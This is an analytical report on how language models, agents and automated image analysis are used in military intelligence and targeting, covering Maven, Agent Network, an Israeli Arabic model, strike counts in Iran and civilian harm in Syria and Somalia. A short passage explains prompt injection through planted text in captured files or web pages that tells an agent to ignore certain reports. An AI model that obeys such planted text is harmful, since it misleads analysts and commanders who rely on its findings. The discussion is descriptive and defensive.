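An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model proposes a search, other software carries it out and adds the results to the context, and the model then proposes the next step or stops. An agent investigating the farm might find the owner's name, look for it in translated phone calls, request satellite pictures for the dates of those calls and draft a report. Solopova and colleagues gathered their reports with agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents browsed the websites of more than a hundred publishers and downloaded the reports in one session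 in May 2026. People then opened and checked about a third of the documents.

An agent can follow a lead through several databases without waiting for a person to write each query, but an early mistake can affect everything that follows. If an agent makes ten choices and each is right 95 percent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 percent of the time. Real agents can do better, because a later result may contradict an earlier one and send the agent back. The agent is less likely to find such a contradiction if the first mistake also determines where it looks. Once a passage has linked the farm to a missile unit, the agent may search for fuel deliveries and radio traffic, find both, and never check the harvest dates.

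Results also depend heavily on the model. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) tested agents on finding information in long documentation for public American data sets, combining it and writing code to compute answers. It found large differences even among the leading models of the time.

### Language models in the Maven Smart System

Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes several language-model tools in the Maven Smart System. Maven Threads lets users upload documents and ask questions about them. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that have access to an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people who don't write code build functions that call a language model.

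Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from image software and find patterns over time. They could find that trucks reach the farm every third night, which no single photograph shows. But a detector's mistakes can form patterns too. If a rock's shadow resembles a launcher every sunny afternoon, the software will produce a regular series of false detections, and a language model that receives only the records can't check them against the images.

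Batir also said the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration of functions the company was still planning, an analyst asked an assistant about the battlefield, received several proposed courses of action and used the same screen to start carrying out parts of a plan. In March 2026 the company described a working connection that fed drone detections into Maven, and an agent recommended next steps. These are a supplier's demonstrations, so they show what the software is meant to do but not how often its recommendations are good. An anonymous NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, which doesn't measure quality either.

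Language models also help with the paperwork of sharing intelligence. Before American officials give a report to an ally, they must check whether disclosure rules allow it, which is notoriously slow. Maven's disclosure tool tracks and processes requests, and includes a library of these policies that a language model can search. Wrongly approving a request is worse than wrongly delaying one, because it may reveal a secret source to a foreign government, which can't be undone.

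Maven used Anthropic's Claude for its language functions until a dispute over limits on Claude's use led the Pentagon to order a replacement. CSIS found it unclear whose models would replace it. All American combatant commands now use Maven to analyse intelligence and operational data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), though they may not all use its language models. A month earlier, sources told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had disclosed very little about progress beyond fragmented deployments (*Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026).

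### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced a set of AI agents for battle management and targeting. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, and the contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a younger company that makes software for coordinating agents. The aim is to embed agents in command systems such as Maven, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

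The announcement says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. Yet software that reduces thousands of reports to a few options does part of the selecting, because a commander can reject all the options but cannot choose one that the agents left out. The Department of War promised rigorous testing but published no error rates.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports a theoretical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text, and Sikka argues that it must therefore make things up when a task needs more. This limit matters less for agents than it seems to, because an agent can write out intermediate steps or hand a calculation to another program.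 A defence intelligence security official outside the programme raised a more practical worry. Many Pentagon offices are building their own agents, and the official said that tracking how each one performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

### Unit 8200's model of spoken Arabic

Israel has gone further by training a language model on intercepted conversations. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reported that Unit 8200 was building the model from 100 billion words of Arabic. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that it existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

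The unit built its own model partly because OpenAI refused to let it run ChatGPT's model on the unit's closed network, and partly because the models of the time handled formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Private phone calls are full of dialect that never appears on the internet, so even a call about meeting outside a school was "gold" for training, one source said. Saying 100 billion words at a normal pace would take about 11 million hours. Only part of the text came from surveillance, but most of the people whose calls the unit used were not suspected of anything.

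Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, said officers could ask such a system whether two people had ever met. Training a model on calls is a poor way to make that possible. The model learns how people speak but does not store each call as a record it can look up, so it may invent a plausible answer that no recording supports. An answer would be useful as evidence only if it came from a search that led the officer to the call itself. Goshen warned that such models often give answers that make no sense.

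Smaller language models were already in use. They transcribed calls, translated them into Hebrew and searched them for keywords, so that commanders in the West Bank could search intelligence without knowing Arabic or relying on the unit's linguists. One model identified people whose words suggested "troublemaking", and the army also used language models to predict who might throw stones at soldiers. The sources said these tools had greatly increased the number of arrests. The sources were less concerned about accuracy, because a vague suspicion was often enough to detain someone without trial. The army declined to answer specific questions and said it used technology in a rigorous process to ensure accurate intelligence.

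### A public test of triage, research and drafting

No military has published a test of how well language models do such work from start to finish. The closest public equivalent is in cyber security, where analysts sort through articles about attacks, research the important ones and write reports. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from the daily work of threat analysts at Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. The analysts say one incident usually takes them several hours.

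In the triage stage, the models had to decide which of 488 articles deserved further work. In the research stage, they started from 55 articles and searched the web for more information about the same incidents. Drafting included finding technical indicators, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious file, and matching the attack to techniques in a public catalogue. The models also had to describe the attacker and explain how the attack happened. The table leaves out a smaller fourth model.

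| Task | GPT-4o | o3-mini | GPT-4o with extra security training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage from summaries: precision / recall | 36% / 99% | 40% / 91% | 34% / 98% |
| Web pages with new information, per incident | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Technical indicators: precision | 82% | 85% | 88% |
| Attack techniques: precision / recall | 28% / 23% | 35% / 18% | 24% / 18% |
| Accuracy of the account of the attacker, out of 5 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
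| Accuracy of the account of the cause, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

The triage rates imply that the experts had accepted 99 articles. GPT-4o accepted 98 of these and 175 others, so analysts using it could still skip 215 of the 488 articles but would miss one that the experts had accepted. It processed the summaries in about 12 minutes and used 430,000 tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for models. o3-mini took 86 minutes and used slightly more tokens.

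The drafts were better on how an attack had happened than on who was behind it. Some errors were specific and misleading. For example, a model presented the identifier of a software revision as the fingerprint of a malicious file. Some scores are also less trustworthy than others. A language model counted a web page as useful if it contained anything new, so a page of new falsehoods would have passed. The printed scores of o3-mini and the specially trained GPT-4o on who was behind the attack agree to within 0.001 on all six criteria, which looks like a copying mistake.

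Chen and colleagues then added an agent that checks technical details against outside databases and learns from experts' corrections. According to the text, this raised precision on technical indicators by 26 percentage points, but the detailed results show gains of only 2 to 5 points. With GPT-4o, the job took 38 minutes instead of 10. Other gains were larger. For example, the accuracy of GPT-4o's accounts of attackers rose from 1.5 to 2.7. In one case, the agent found that many routers had left the factory with a built-in administrator account that had a blank password, which the attackers had exploited. The analyst had read several articles and missed it. The researchers say that the agent cannot yet do the whole job without human oversight.

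All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. They may well still be better at describing events than attributing them, because attribution depends on connecting scattered clues rather than restating an article. That difference also matters more in war, where the main question is often who ordered an action.

Military intelligence has the same three stages, but its sources are harder to check. An analyst can't check an informant's account of the farm against a database, as a threat analyst can with a file's fingerprint. The material includes images and intercepts as well as articles, and the enemy is trying to mislead whoever reads it. CyberThreat-Eval is therefore probably an easier test than a military version would be. A good draft also doesn't guarantee a good decision, and *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber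 Investigations* (2026), a survey of such systems, found no paper that measured whether AI-assisted intelligence made decisions faster or more accurate.

### Several reports from one source

Suppose an intercept places a launcher at a farm. A liaison officer repeats the claim, an allied service rewrites it, and a news site quotes the allied service. An agent that searches for the farm then finds four documents that agree, although all the information came from the intercept.

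The weight that agreeing reports deserve depends on how closely their errors are linked. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated this weight for reports that are each right 65 percent of the time. The last column of the table applies their weights to three reports that all say a launcher is present, given a 50 percent chance of one being there before the reports came in.

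| Correlation between the reports' errors | Value of three reports, in independent reports | Chance that a launcher is there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 65% |

A common remedy is to instruct the model to count each source only once. In November 2026, Shao and colleagues published a test of this instruction on four current models, using 2,976 invented cases that each contained six reports from two sources. When the reports from each source were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answers without the instruction. They followed it in all 744 cases, which made their answers worse, typically by about 20 percentage points. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent, but improved them when the reports were copies.

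So the strongest models can weigh linked reports correctly if they know how the reports are linked. The test's prompts stated the links, but in practice these are what an analyst most needs to find out. Comparing the reports' wording may not reveal them. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a detector based on textual similarity never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten. Checking whether a report added new names or quotations worked better, and in one test it reduced a model's acceptance of reworded lies from 67 to 41 percent. An enemy could weaken that defence by inventing a few details for each copy.

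*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that three agents that share an underlying model or document collection may supply much less independent information than their number suggests. If three agents agree about the farm after retrieving the same intercept, the commander still has only that intercept as evidence.

### Lost doubt and planted text

A summary can change an informant's "may have moved" to "moved", and a summary of that summary can then present the movement as fact. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models used few hedging words and reported an average confidence of 94 percent, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Another study in the review found that models were less likely to explain probabilities in more severe scenarios, which would include much of military intelligence. Some of this research dates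 from 2023, so the exact figures may no longer hold. A system can reduce the problem by keeping the original wording and its confidence level with each summary.

Planted text is harder to guard against because a model receives its instructions and its documents as one stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, a captured file or public web page could contain an instruction to ignore reports about the eastern road. A chatbot that followed the instruction would give one bad answer, but an agent might also stop searching for the road or send a file elsewhere. The enemy can also publish a false story under a respected name, without including any instructions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even when nothing in the text confirms that origin.

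### The standards that human analysts have to meet

American agencies already have rules against most of these faults. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 requires analysis to be "timely, objective, and independent of political considerations" and sets nine standards for it. Among other things, analysts must explain their uncertainty, distinguish the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments, consider alternatives and say when a judgment has changed. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) applies these standards to AI systems. A companion directive, ICD 206, covers sourcing, including statements about what affects a source's quality and credibility, according to *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (2019).

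A summary breaks the rule on uncertainty if it changes "may have moved" to "moved", and it breaks the rules on sourcing if it presents four retellings of one intercept as four sources. But a draft can also meet the standards in form only, because a model can easily add a paragraph of alternatives that no one seriously considered, or attach "moderate confidence" to a judgment without weighing the evidence.

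The CIA wants models to help apply tradecraft standards as well as follow them. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments and compare drafts with those standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking for them, but key judgments are where a report states what the analyst thinks. A model can reliably notice that a draft lacks a statement of confidence, but it can't tell that two sources are the same person unless something in the files shows it.

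Human analysts break these rules too. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced that it would retract or substantially revise 19 of its own products because they failed to meet its standards and were not independent of politics. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds of reports from the past decade. Presidents choose the board's members, so its choices may also have been political, and the 19 products are not a measure of how often analysts err. People also double count, a habit psychologists call correlation neglect.

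People disagree even about whether an answer matches its sources. In a study by Solopova and colleagues, three analysts rated 100 answers on a three-point scale for faithfulness to the retrieved passages. All three gave the same mark to only 58 answers. Most of the disagreements were about whether an answer was good or merely acceptable, and one analyst was consistently stricter than the other two.

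## How much intelligence work is now done without people?

Some American intelligence now reaches readers without an analyst working on it. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the agency was marking such products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and location data). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* quotes him telling a technology conference that what the reader sees "has not been touched by human hands".

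### The machine-generated label

Whitworth did not describe an actual product, and NGA would not release the label's full text, but he said it includes a matrix showing whether software handled the dissemination or the exploitation of the image itself. If an analyst found the launcher and software only sent out the report, a person has already checked the finding, but if software did both, the reader may be the first person to ask whether the launcher is really there. Whitworth also called the products "100 percent machine-generated", but the matrix would have little purpose if that were true of all of them.

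Whitworth wanted combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know how a product was made so they could ask further questions. That leaves some of the checking to people who have less time than an analyst and may never see the original image. He made an exception for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, where a person may need to double-check the model. Two weeks earlier, he had described these three tasks as the core of NGA's work. The unchecked products are therefore probably ones where a mistake would do less harm.

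The closest to an overall figure has since come from NGA's deputy director. In *National Security Space Programs*, Markham (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that tools for detecting changes, extracting features and recognising patterns "accomplish about 30 percent of basic analytic work". He did not define basic analytic work or say whether he was measuring hours, images or tasks. His statement follows a description of NGA's regional edge nodes, so the figure may cover only the work done there. It also covers only basic work, so if that fills half of an analyst's day, 30 percent of it is 15 percent of the day.

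Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, Whitworth's successor, said in May 2026 that the agency was finishing a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). But NGA was still seeking suppliers of some fairly basic tools. In March it asked industry for a system to extract buildings, roads and terrain from images and maps, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. NGA moves to replace manual geospatial analysis with AI*. In July it sought commercial AI to detect changes worldwide, Vance (2026) reported in *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*.

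### From the satellite to the strike

The table follows the work step by step, mostly in American systems.

| Step | What software does by itself | What people do | Planned or demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directing sensors | Some commercial tools schedule follow-up passes | Set priorities and share out satellite time | Wider use of one sensor's finding to direct another |
| Detection | Marks millions of objects a day | Confirm or correct the marks they open | Change detection for the whole world |
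| Fusion | Puts many feeds on one map and links records | Correct the wrong links they notice | Agents that search across systems |
| Reporting | Produces some labelled GEOINT | Check products for targeting, warning and navigation | Drafts of key judgments at the CIA |
| Dissemination | Sends out some products and approved material | Decide what allies may receive | AI help with disclosure decisions |
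| Target nomination | Compares sources and lists candidates | Select every target, under Pentagon policy | Agents that offer options "within seconds" |
| Weapon matching | Ranks aircraft and weapons | Choose one | A message straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer |
| Approval | Nothing, under Pentagon policy | Order the strike | One tap on a phone that sets off the remaining steps |

Detection is the most automated stage of intelligence work, and automation decreases towards the decision to strike. It is also uneven at the first stage, requesting images. Markham describes NGA staff and their partners sitting side by side to balance competing requests for satellite time. Software has mainly made the requests quicker to write. In exercises in 2024, a simplified interface cut the time needed to request an image from 60 minutes to five, according to Whitworth, but a person still decided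 what to ask for.

Automation is further along in map-making. NGA produced 7,500 new maps of Latin America in about eight weeks. Whitworth said that each map used to take about two months and now takes 20 minutes, and that the whole job would once have taken seven and a half years. In working hours, the time per map fell about 1,000-fold, but the time for the whole job fell only about 50-fold. Perhaps far fewer people worked on the new maps, or checking them took much of the eight weeks. NGA's maritime safety office also categorises 1,100 automated messages a day with 35 percent fewer data-entry errors than before, one of the few published figures about quality rather than speed.

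The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, says it delivers data from several intelligence disciplines "at machine speed and global scale". This describes the delivery of the data, which may still need an analyst once it arrives.

The work in the last three rows of the table could be reduced to a single human decision. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reported for the defence publisher Janes on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026. According to the report, parts of the software behind the Maven Smart System can be automated to the point where a person only approves a target and the system makes every other connection between sensor and weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground used a phone or tablet to approve targeting information and pass it on. A Palantir representative also described sending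 a message over Link 16, a military data link, to an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot would then only have to confirm the attack by releasing the missile.

Palantir's UK defence lead, Polly Scully, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. Rozouvan says some European militaries are further along than others in connecting sensors to weapons automatically.

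Deliberate planning normally spreads these decisions over several offices. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives the journalist Shashank Joshi's account of the sequence. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and list places not to strike. A specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer explains the consequences of the strikes. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for aircrews. If one soldier with a tablet approves a target and software does the rest, the lawyer and the weapons specialist may never see that strike.

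### Twenty people against 2,000

The best-known claim about Maven's productivity comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco wrote in 2024 that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using the Maven Smart System had matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war. The older cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history, had "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". Whitworth repeated the comparison in May 2025 and said that the small team had outperformed the older cell. CSIS quoted Probasco's version in 2026 as the most striking public measure of the system's gains, so all three publications are probably repeating a single claim.

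Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise, in June 2023. The report gives no reference for the two staff numbers and no error rate for either cell. It also does not define "performance", which could mean the number of targets handled in a day or the time from finding a target to firing at it.

The conditions also differed, since the Iraq cell worked in a war against people who were trying to hide, while the Corps worked in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The figure of 2,000 may also include people outside the Iraq cell who supplied it with intelligence, while the figure of 20 covers only the new cell's own members. At least 21 software companies had helped develop the system, and some of their staff worked beside the soldiers. Even a saving of ten to one, instead of 100 to one, would be very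 large, but nobody has published a fair count.

Probasco also reports that Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. This is a goal, not a result. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, with no time for other work.

Other official figures show best-case rather than typical speed. Markham says that, according to combatant commands, Maven has cut the time needed to find an object of interest "by as much as 80 percent in some cases". Whitworth said that in one exercise, one unit's targeting cell cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes.

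### From 100 targets a day to 5,000

The Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to Manson's figures in GZERO Media (2026). That increase matches the fivefold gain that an NGA official credited to language models. The same official put the earlier gain from image recognition at tenfold, according to CSIS, so the figure before image recognition would have been about 100 targets a day.

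The figure of 5,000 targets processed a day describes the system's capacity, not the number of strikes. At that rate, the system would handle a target every 17 seconds around the clock. It is unclear whether a "processed" target is one that a person has accepted or one that software has only put on a screen, and people would review targets much more slowly than software can list them.

The figures from real operations are smaller. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find "points of interest" for Ukrainian forces. According to Kraus, it passed on 70 on some days, and its daily record was 267. The Corps made the locations slightly imprecise, so the Ukrainians still had work to do before they could strike.

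### The first day of the Iran war

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war that began on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced the strike count at a briefing two days into the war. CSIS calls it "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before the Maven Smart System, but does not name an earlier campaign for comparison.

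In the Department of War's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, Caine also said that the operation followed "months, and in some cases, years of deliberate planning" against this set of targets, and mentioned "hundreds of pre-planned targets". He did not say how many of the first 1,000 targets had been planned beforehand. Most of them probably had, because the first targets included headquarters, missile sites, communications and air defences, according to Defense One, and many of these stay in one place for years. Ships and mobile launchers move, so planners would have needed fresh positions for them.

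Later totals support this reading. US Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets after 48 hours (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*) and 5,500 by 11 March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The daily rates below are approximate because most of these totals are rounded minimums.

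| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second 24 hours | 250 | 250 |
| Rest of the period to 11 March | 4,250 | 450 |
| 12 March to the 38th day | 7,500 | 280 |

The first day's targets seem more likely to have come from a prepared list, struck all at once for surprise, than from new analysis, because the rate fell by three quarters on the second day. New analysis would probably have kept producing targets at a similar rate. The later rate of 450 a day may better reflect Maven's contribution, but some of those targets may also have come from the old database.

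Israel's campaign in Lebanon in September 2024 began similarly, with 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and then a drop to 280, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. In Gaza, Israel announced 11,000 targets in 23 days, about 478 a day, which is above the American average of about 340 in Iran. These campaigns show that an army can reach such totals without the United States' particular system or an air force as large as America's. Because Israel had its own targeting software, they can't show what an air force would achieve without AI. The word "target" can also cover different things. In Iran, Israel reported 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, so comparing one country's strikes with another's targets is misleading.

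Manson herself told Hendrix that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI". Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that AI lets planners do hours or days of work in seconds, and there is no good reason to doubt that it saved time. But a military can strike only as many targets as it has aircraft and munitions for. Defense One reported that the war revealed a need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of the munitions stock. This suggests that weapons were at least sometimes scarcer than targets. On average, American forces struck about 7 percent of the 5,000 targets a day that Maven could supposedly process.

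None of these counts measures quality. The girls' school in Minab, which American forces hit on the first day, would add one to the total, just as a missile site would.

### How far Maven has spread

Two related systems share the Maven name, and reports often mix up their numbers. NGA Maven is the AI that analyses images and video, and the Maven Smart System is Palantir's platform.

NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Whitworth, and over 30,000 in March 2026, according to Markham. For the Maven Smart System, CSIS extrapolates from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 to about 80,000 a year later, using Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. If CSIS's starting figure was really NGA Maven's user count, the official figures would imply growth of about 50 percent in ten months, far below Palantir's rate.

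The Pentagon's AI office awarded Palantir $513 million in 2024 to extend the Maven Smart System to combatant commands worldwide, and the Army bought $795 million in licences in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). NATO acquired its own version that spring. In March 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer cited five people who said Israel's military was also using Maven.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "programme of record", which gives it a regular place in the Pentagon's budget. He also moved all oversight to the AI office, which had shared responsibility for Maven with NGA since 2022. The Pentagon then requested $2.3 billion in the 2027 budget for Maven and a second battle-management system.

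More Maven users do not necessarily mean more automated intelligence. Defense One reported that by September 2026 the platform was also spreading to logistics, supply chains and budgeting, so its users can include officers who use it to count spare parts.

### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has its own system, Delta, a shared digital map on which its forces combine drone video, sensor data and soldiers' reports. The figures of 70 and 267 points of interest refer to American help through Maven, not to Delta. A shared map saves people from passing reports along, but software does not necessarily interpret those reports.

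The best public evidence for China is what its armed forces try to buy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and says they covered AI for intelligence, surveillance, command and targeting. Another CSET study used 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from the same two years, according to the centre's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* (2025). Requests show what the army wants and contracts show that it has found a supplier, but neither shows whether a system works or how much a person checks. The most sensitive purchases probably never appear in public notices.

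The Chinese military press writes freely about Maven, the American system. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, an October 2026 article from the PLA's daily newspaper, credits Maven with screening about 1,000 key targets in Iran and cutting the time from detection to strike to minutes. The article relies at least partly on foreign media, so it only weakly confirms American claims. It also lists Maven's weaknesses, including lower accuracy under jamming and camouflage, the concentration of secret data in one place, and so much output that commanders may decide more slowly. It does not discuss China's own systems.

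### What has happened to analysts' jobs

So far, the public evidence points more to changed jobs than to lost ones. When Whitworth announced the machine-generated label, he said, "We're not fearful about whether it replaces people's jobs." In March 2026, NGA had over 15,000 staff, contractors and other "GEOINT professionals" at more than 200 sites, according to Markham. A month later, Bredenkamp told Congress that the agency was hiring and retraining people to produce intelligence with AI (*Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, 2026). *Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the agency wants recruits with AI skills and is giving current staff new training.

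Bredenkamp also mentioned a 2025 reorganisation that consolidated functions and removed layers of management, but she did not link it to AI. In their statements, neither she nor Markham said how many analysts the agency has hired, retained or let go.

The growth of the data makes large cuts in analysts less likely for now. Bredenkamp expects the volume of data that NGA takes in to more than triple by 2032. If software does 30 percent of basic analytic work today and that work also triples, software would have to do about 77 percent of it for people to do no more than they do now. NGA could automate most of this work and still need as many analysts, although it could also decide to leave much of the new data unexamined.

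Whitworth saw a new role for experienced analysts as "coaches and mentors" to the models. He mentioned people who had served for more than 40 years and developed an intuitive approach to their work. They presumably developed it over years of the counting and marking that software is now taking over, so the agency will have to find another way to train their successors.

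## Has automated analysis reduced civilian harm?

Most official figures on automated analysis measure speed, but its advocates also argue that it spares civilians. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that a Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology was "critical to both deterrence, the avoidance of wars, and the protection of civilians". The spokesperson added that the US military could now win wars in a "responsible, precise, and technologically-dominant manner".

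The statement doesn't explain how the software protects anyone, but it could plausibly do so in several ways. A detector that searches every image might find the children in a courtyard as well as the launcher beside it. A platform that puts many sources on one map could show a planner that a clinic has moved into a former barracks. Officers who no longer copy data by hand have more time to check it, and a commander who knows exactly where the enemy is can use fewer bombs. Some targeting experts also hope that better-connected systems and more AI will reduce errors, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

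All of this would lower the number of civilians killed in an average strike. The total also depends on how many strikes there are:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

If software halves civilian deaths per strike but helps an air force carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, who thinks armed forces currently use these systems mainly to generate "as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". If he is right, each strike would have to become much safer for total civilian harm to fall.

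O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nearly nine months and many thousands of strikes after the Iran war began. So far, the war has not supported the argument advocates could make that a faster campaign ends a war sooner.

The best evidence for the advocates would be strikes called off because software had detected civilians. Such cases could be common without the public hearing of them, because a cancelled strike leaves no wreckage for reporters to find. The Pentagon could publish a count but does not seem to have done so. The available evidence therefore comes from strikes that took place, and three of the best-known cases involve Maven.

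### Barisha, Syria, 2019

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old man named Barakat home. Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and bought coffee on the way.

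Most of the American surveillance was directed at the compound. Shabibi reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters hit the car, killing both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat's right arm was blown off and his left hand was partly disabled.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. Shabibi's article appears to link Manson's account of the detection to Barakat's account of the attack. The place and the night match, but only the military could confirm that both accounts describe the same vehicle.

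If they do, the software still correctly reported a vehicle. By the usual measure, recall, it even did better than people. But without the detection, the three men might well have driven home unharmed. Finding more objects protects civilians only if somebody can then identify the civilians among them, which a vehicle detector can't do.

When a vehicle is detected late, the commander also lacks information about its earlier movements. An observer who had followed the car from the olive press would have known something about the people in it, but the commander learned of an unexplained vehicle close to his troops in the middle of a raid. He may have had good reason to fear that it carried fighters. The unreleased review might show which way the car was heading, how long he had to decide and what else he knew. Determining how often Maven's detections led to the deaths of civilians rather than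 fighters would require data on more strikes.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

Somalia offers such a set, as Airwars tracks alleged American strikes there. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson, reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed. The investigation compared the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the fourth is deaths divided by strikes.

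| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |

Most of the 54 additional civilian deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. More strikes therefore account for about 35 of the additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for the other 19.

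The change in the risk per strike could be due to chance. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the true risk had stayed the same, a difference this large would appear about one time in four. With counts this small, the true risk could have fallen by about a quarter, nearly tripled, or changed by any amount in between. The figures are therefore poor evidence that strikes became more dangerous, and they do not support the idea that strikes became much safer.

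### What else changed in Somalia

In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), the designation removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. The White House would neither confirm nor deny the change. Bot Mutiny relays that the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

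The new rules came nine months before Maven. The "before" period therefore covers about 15 months under the strict rules and nine under the looser ones, while the whole "after" period falls under the looser ones. The "after" period would probably look worse even if Maven had made no difference.

Strikes were also rising before the software arrived. An archived Bureau of Investigative Journalism report in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the number of the year before. About 11 of those 12 months came before Maven reached Somalia. The Intercept points out that a rise in strikes is consistent with Maven's aim of finding more targets faster, but it is equally consistent with Trump having just made strikes easier to approve.

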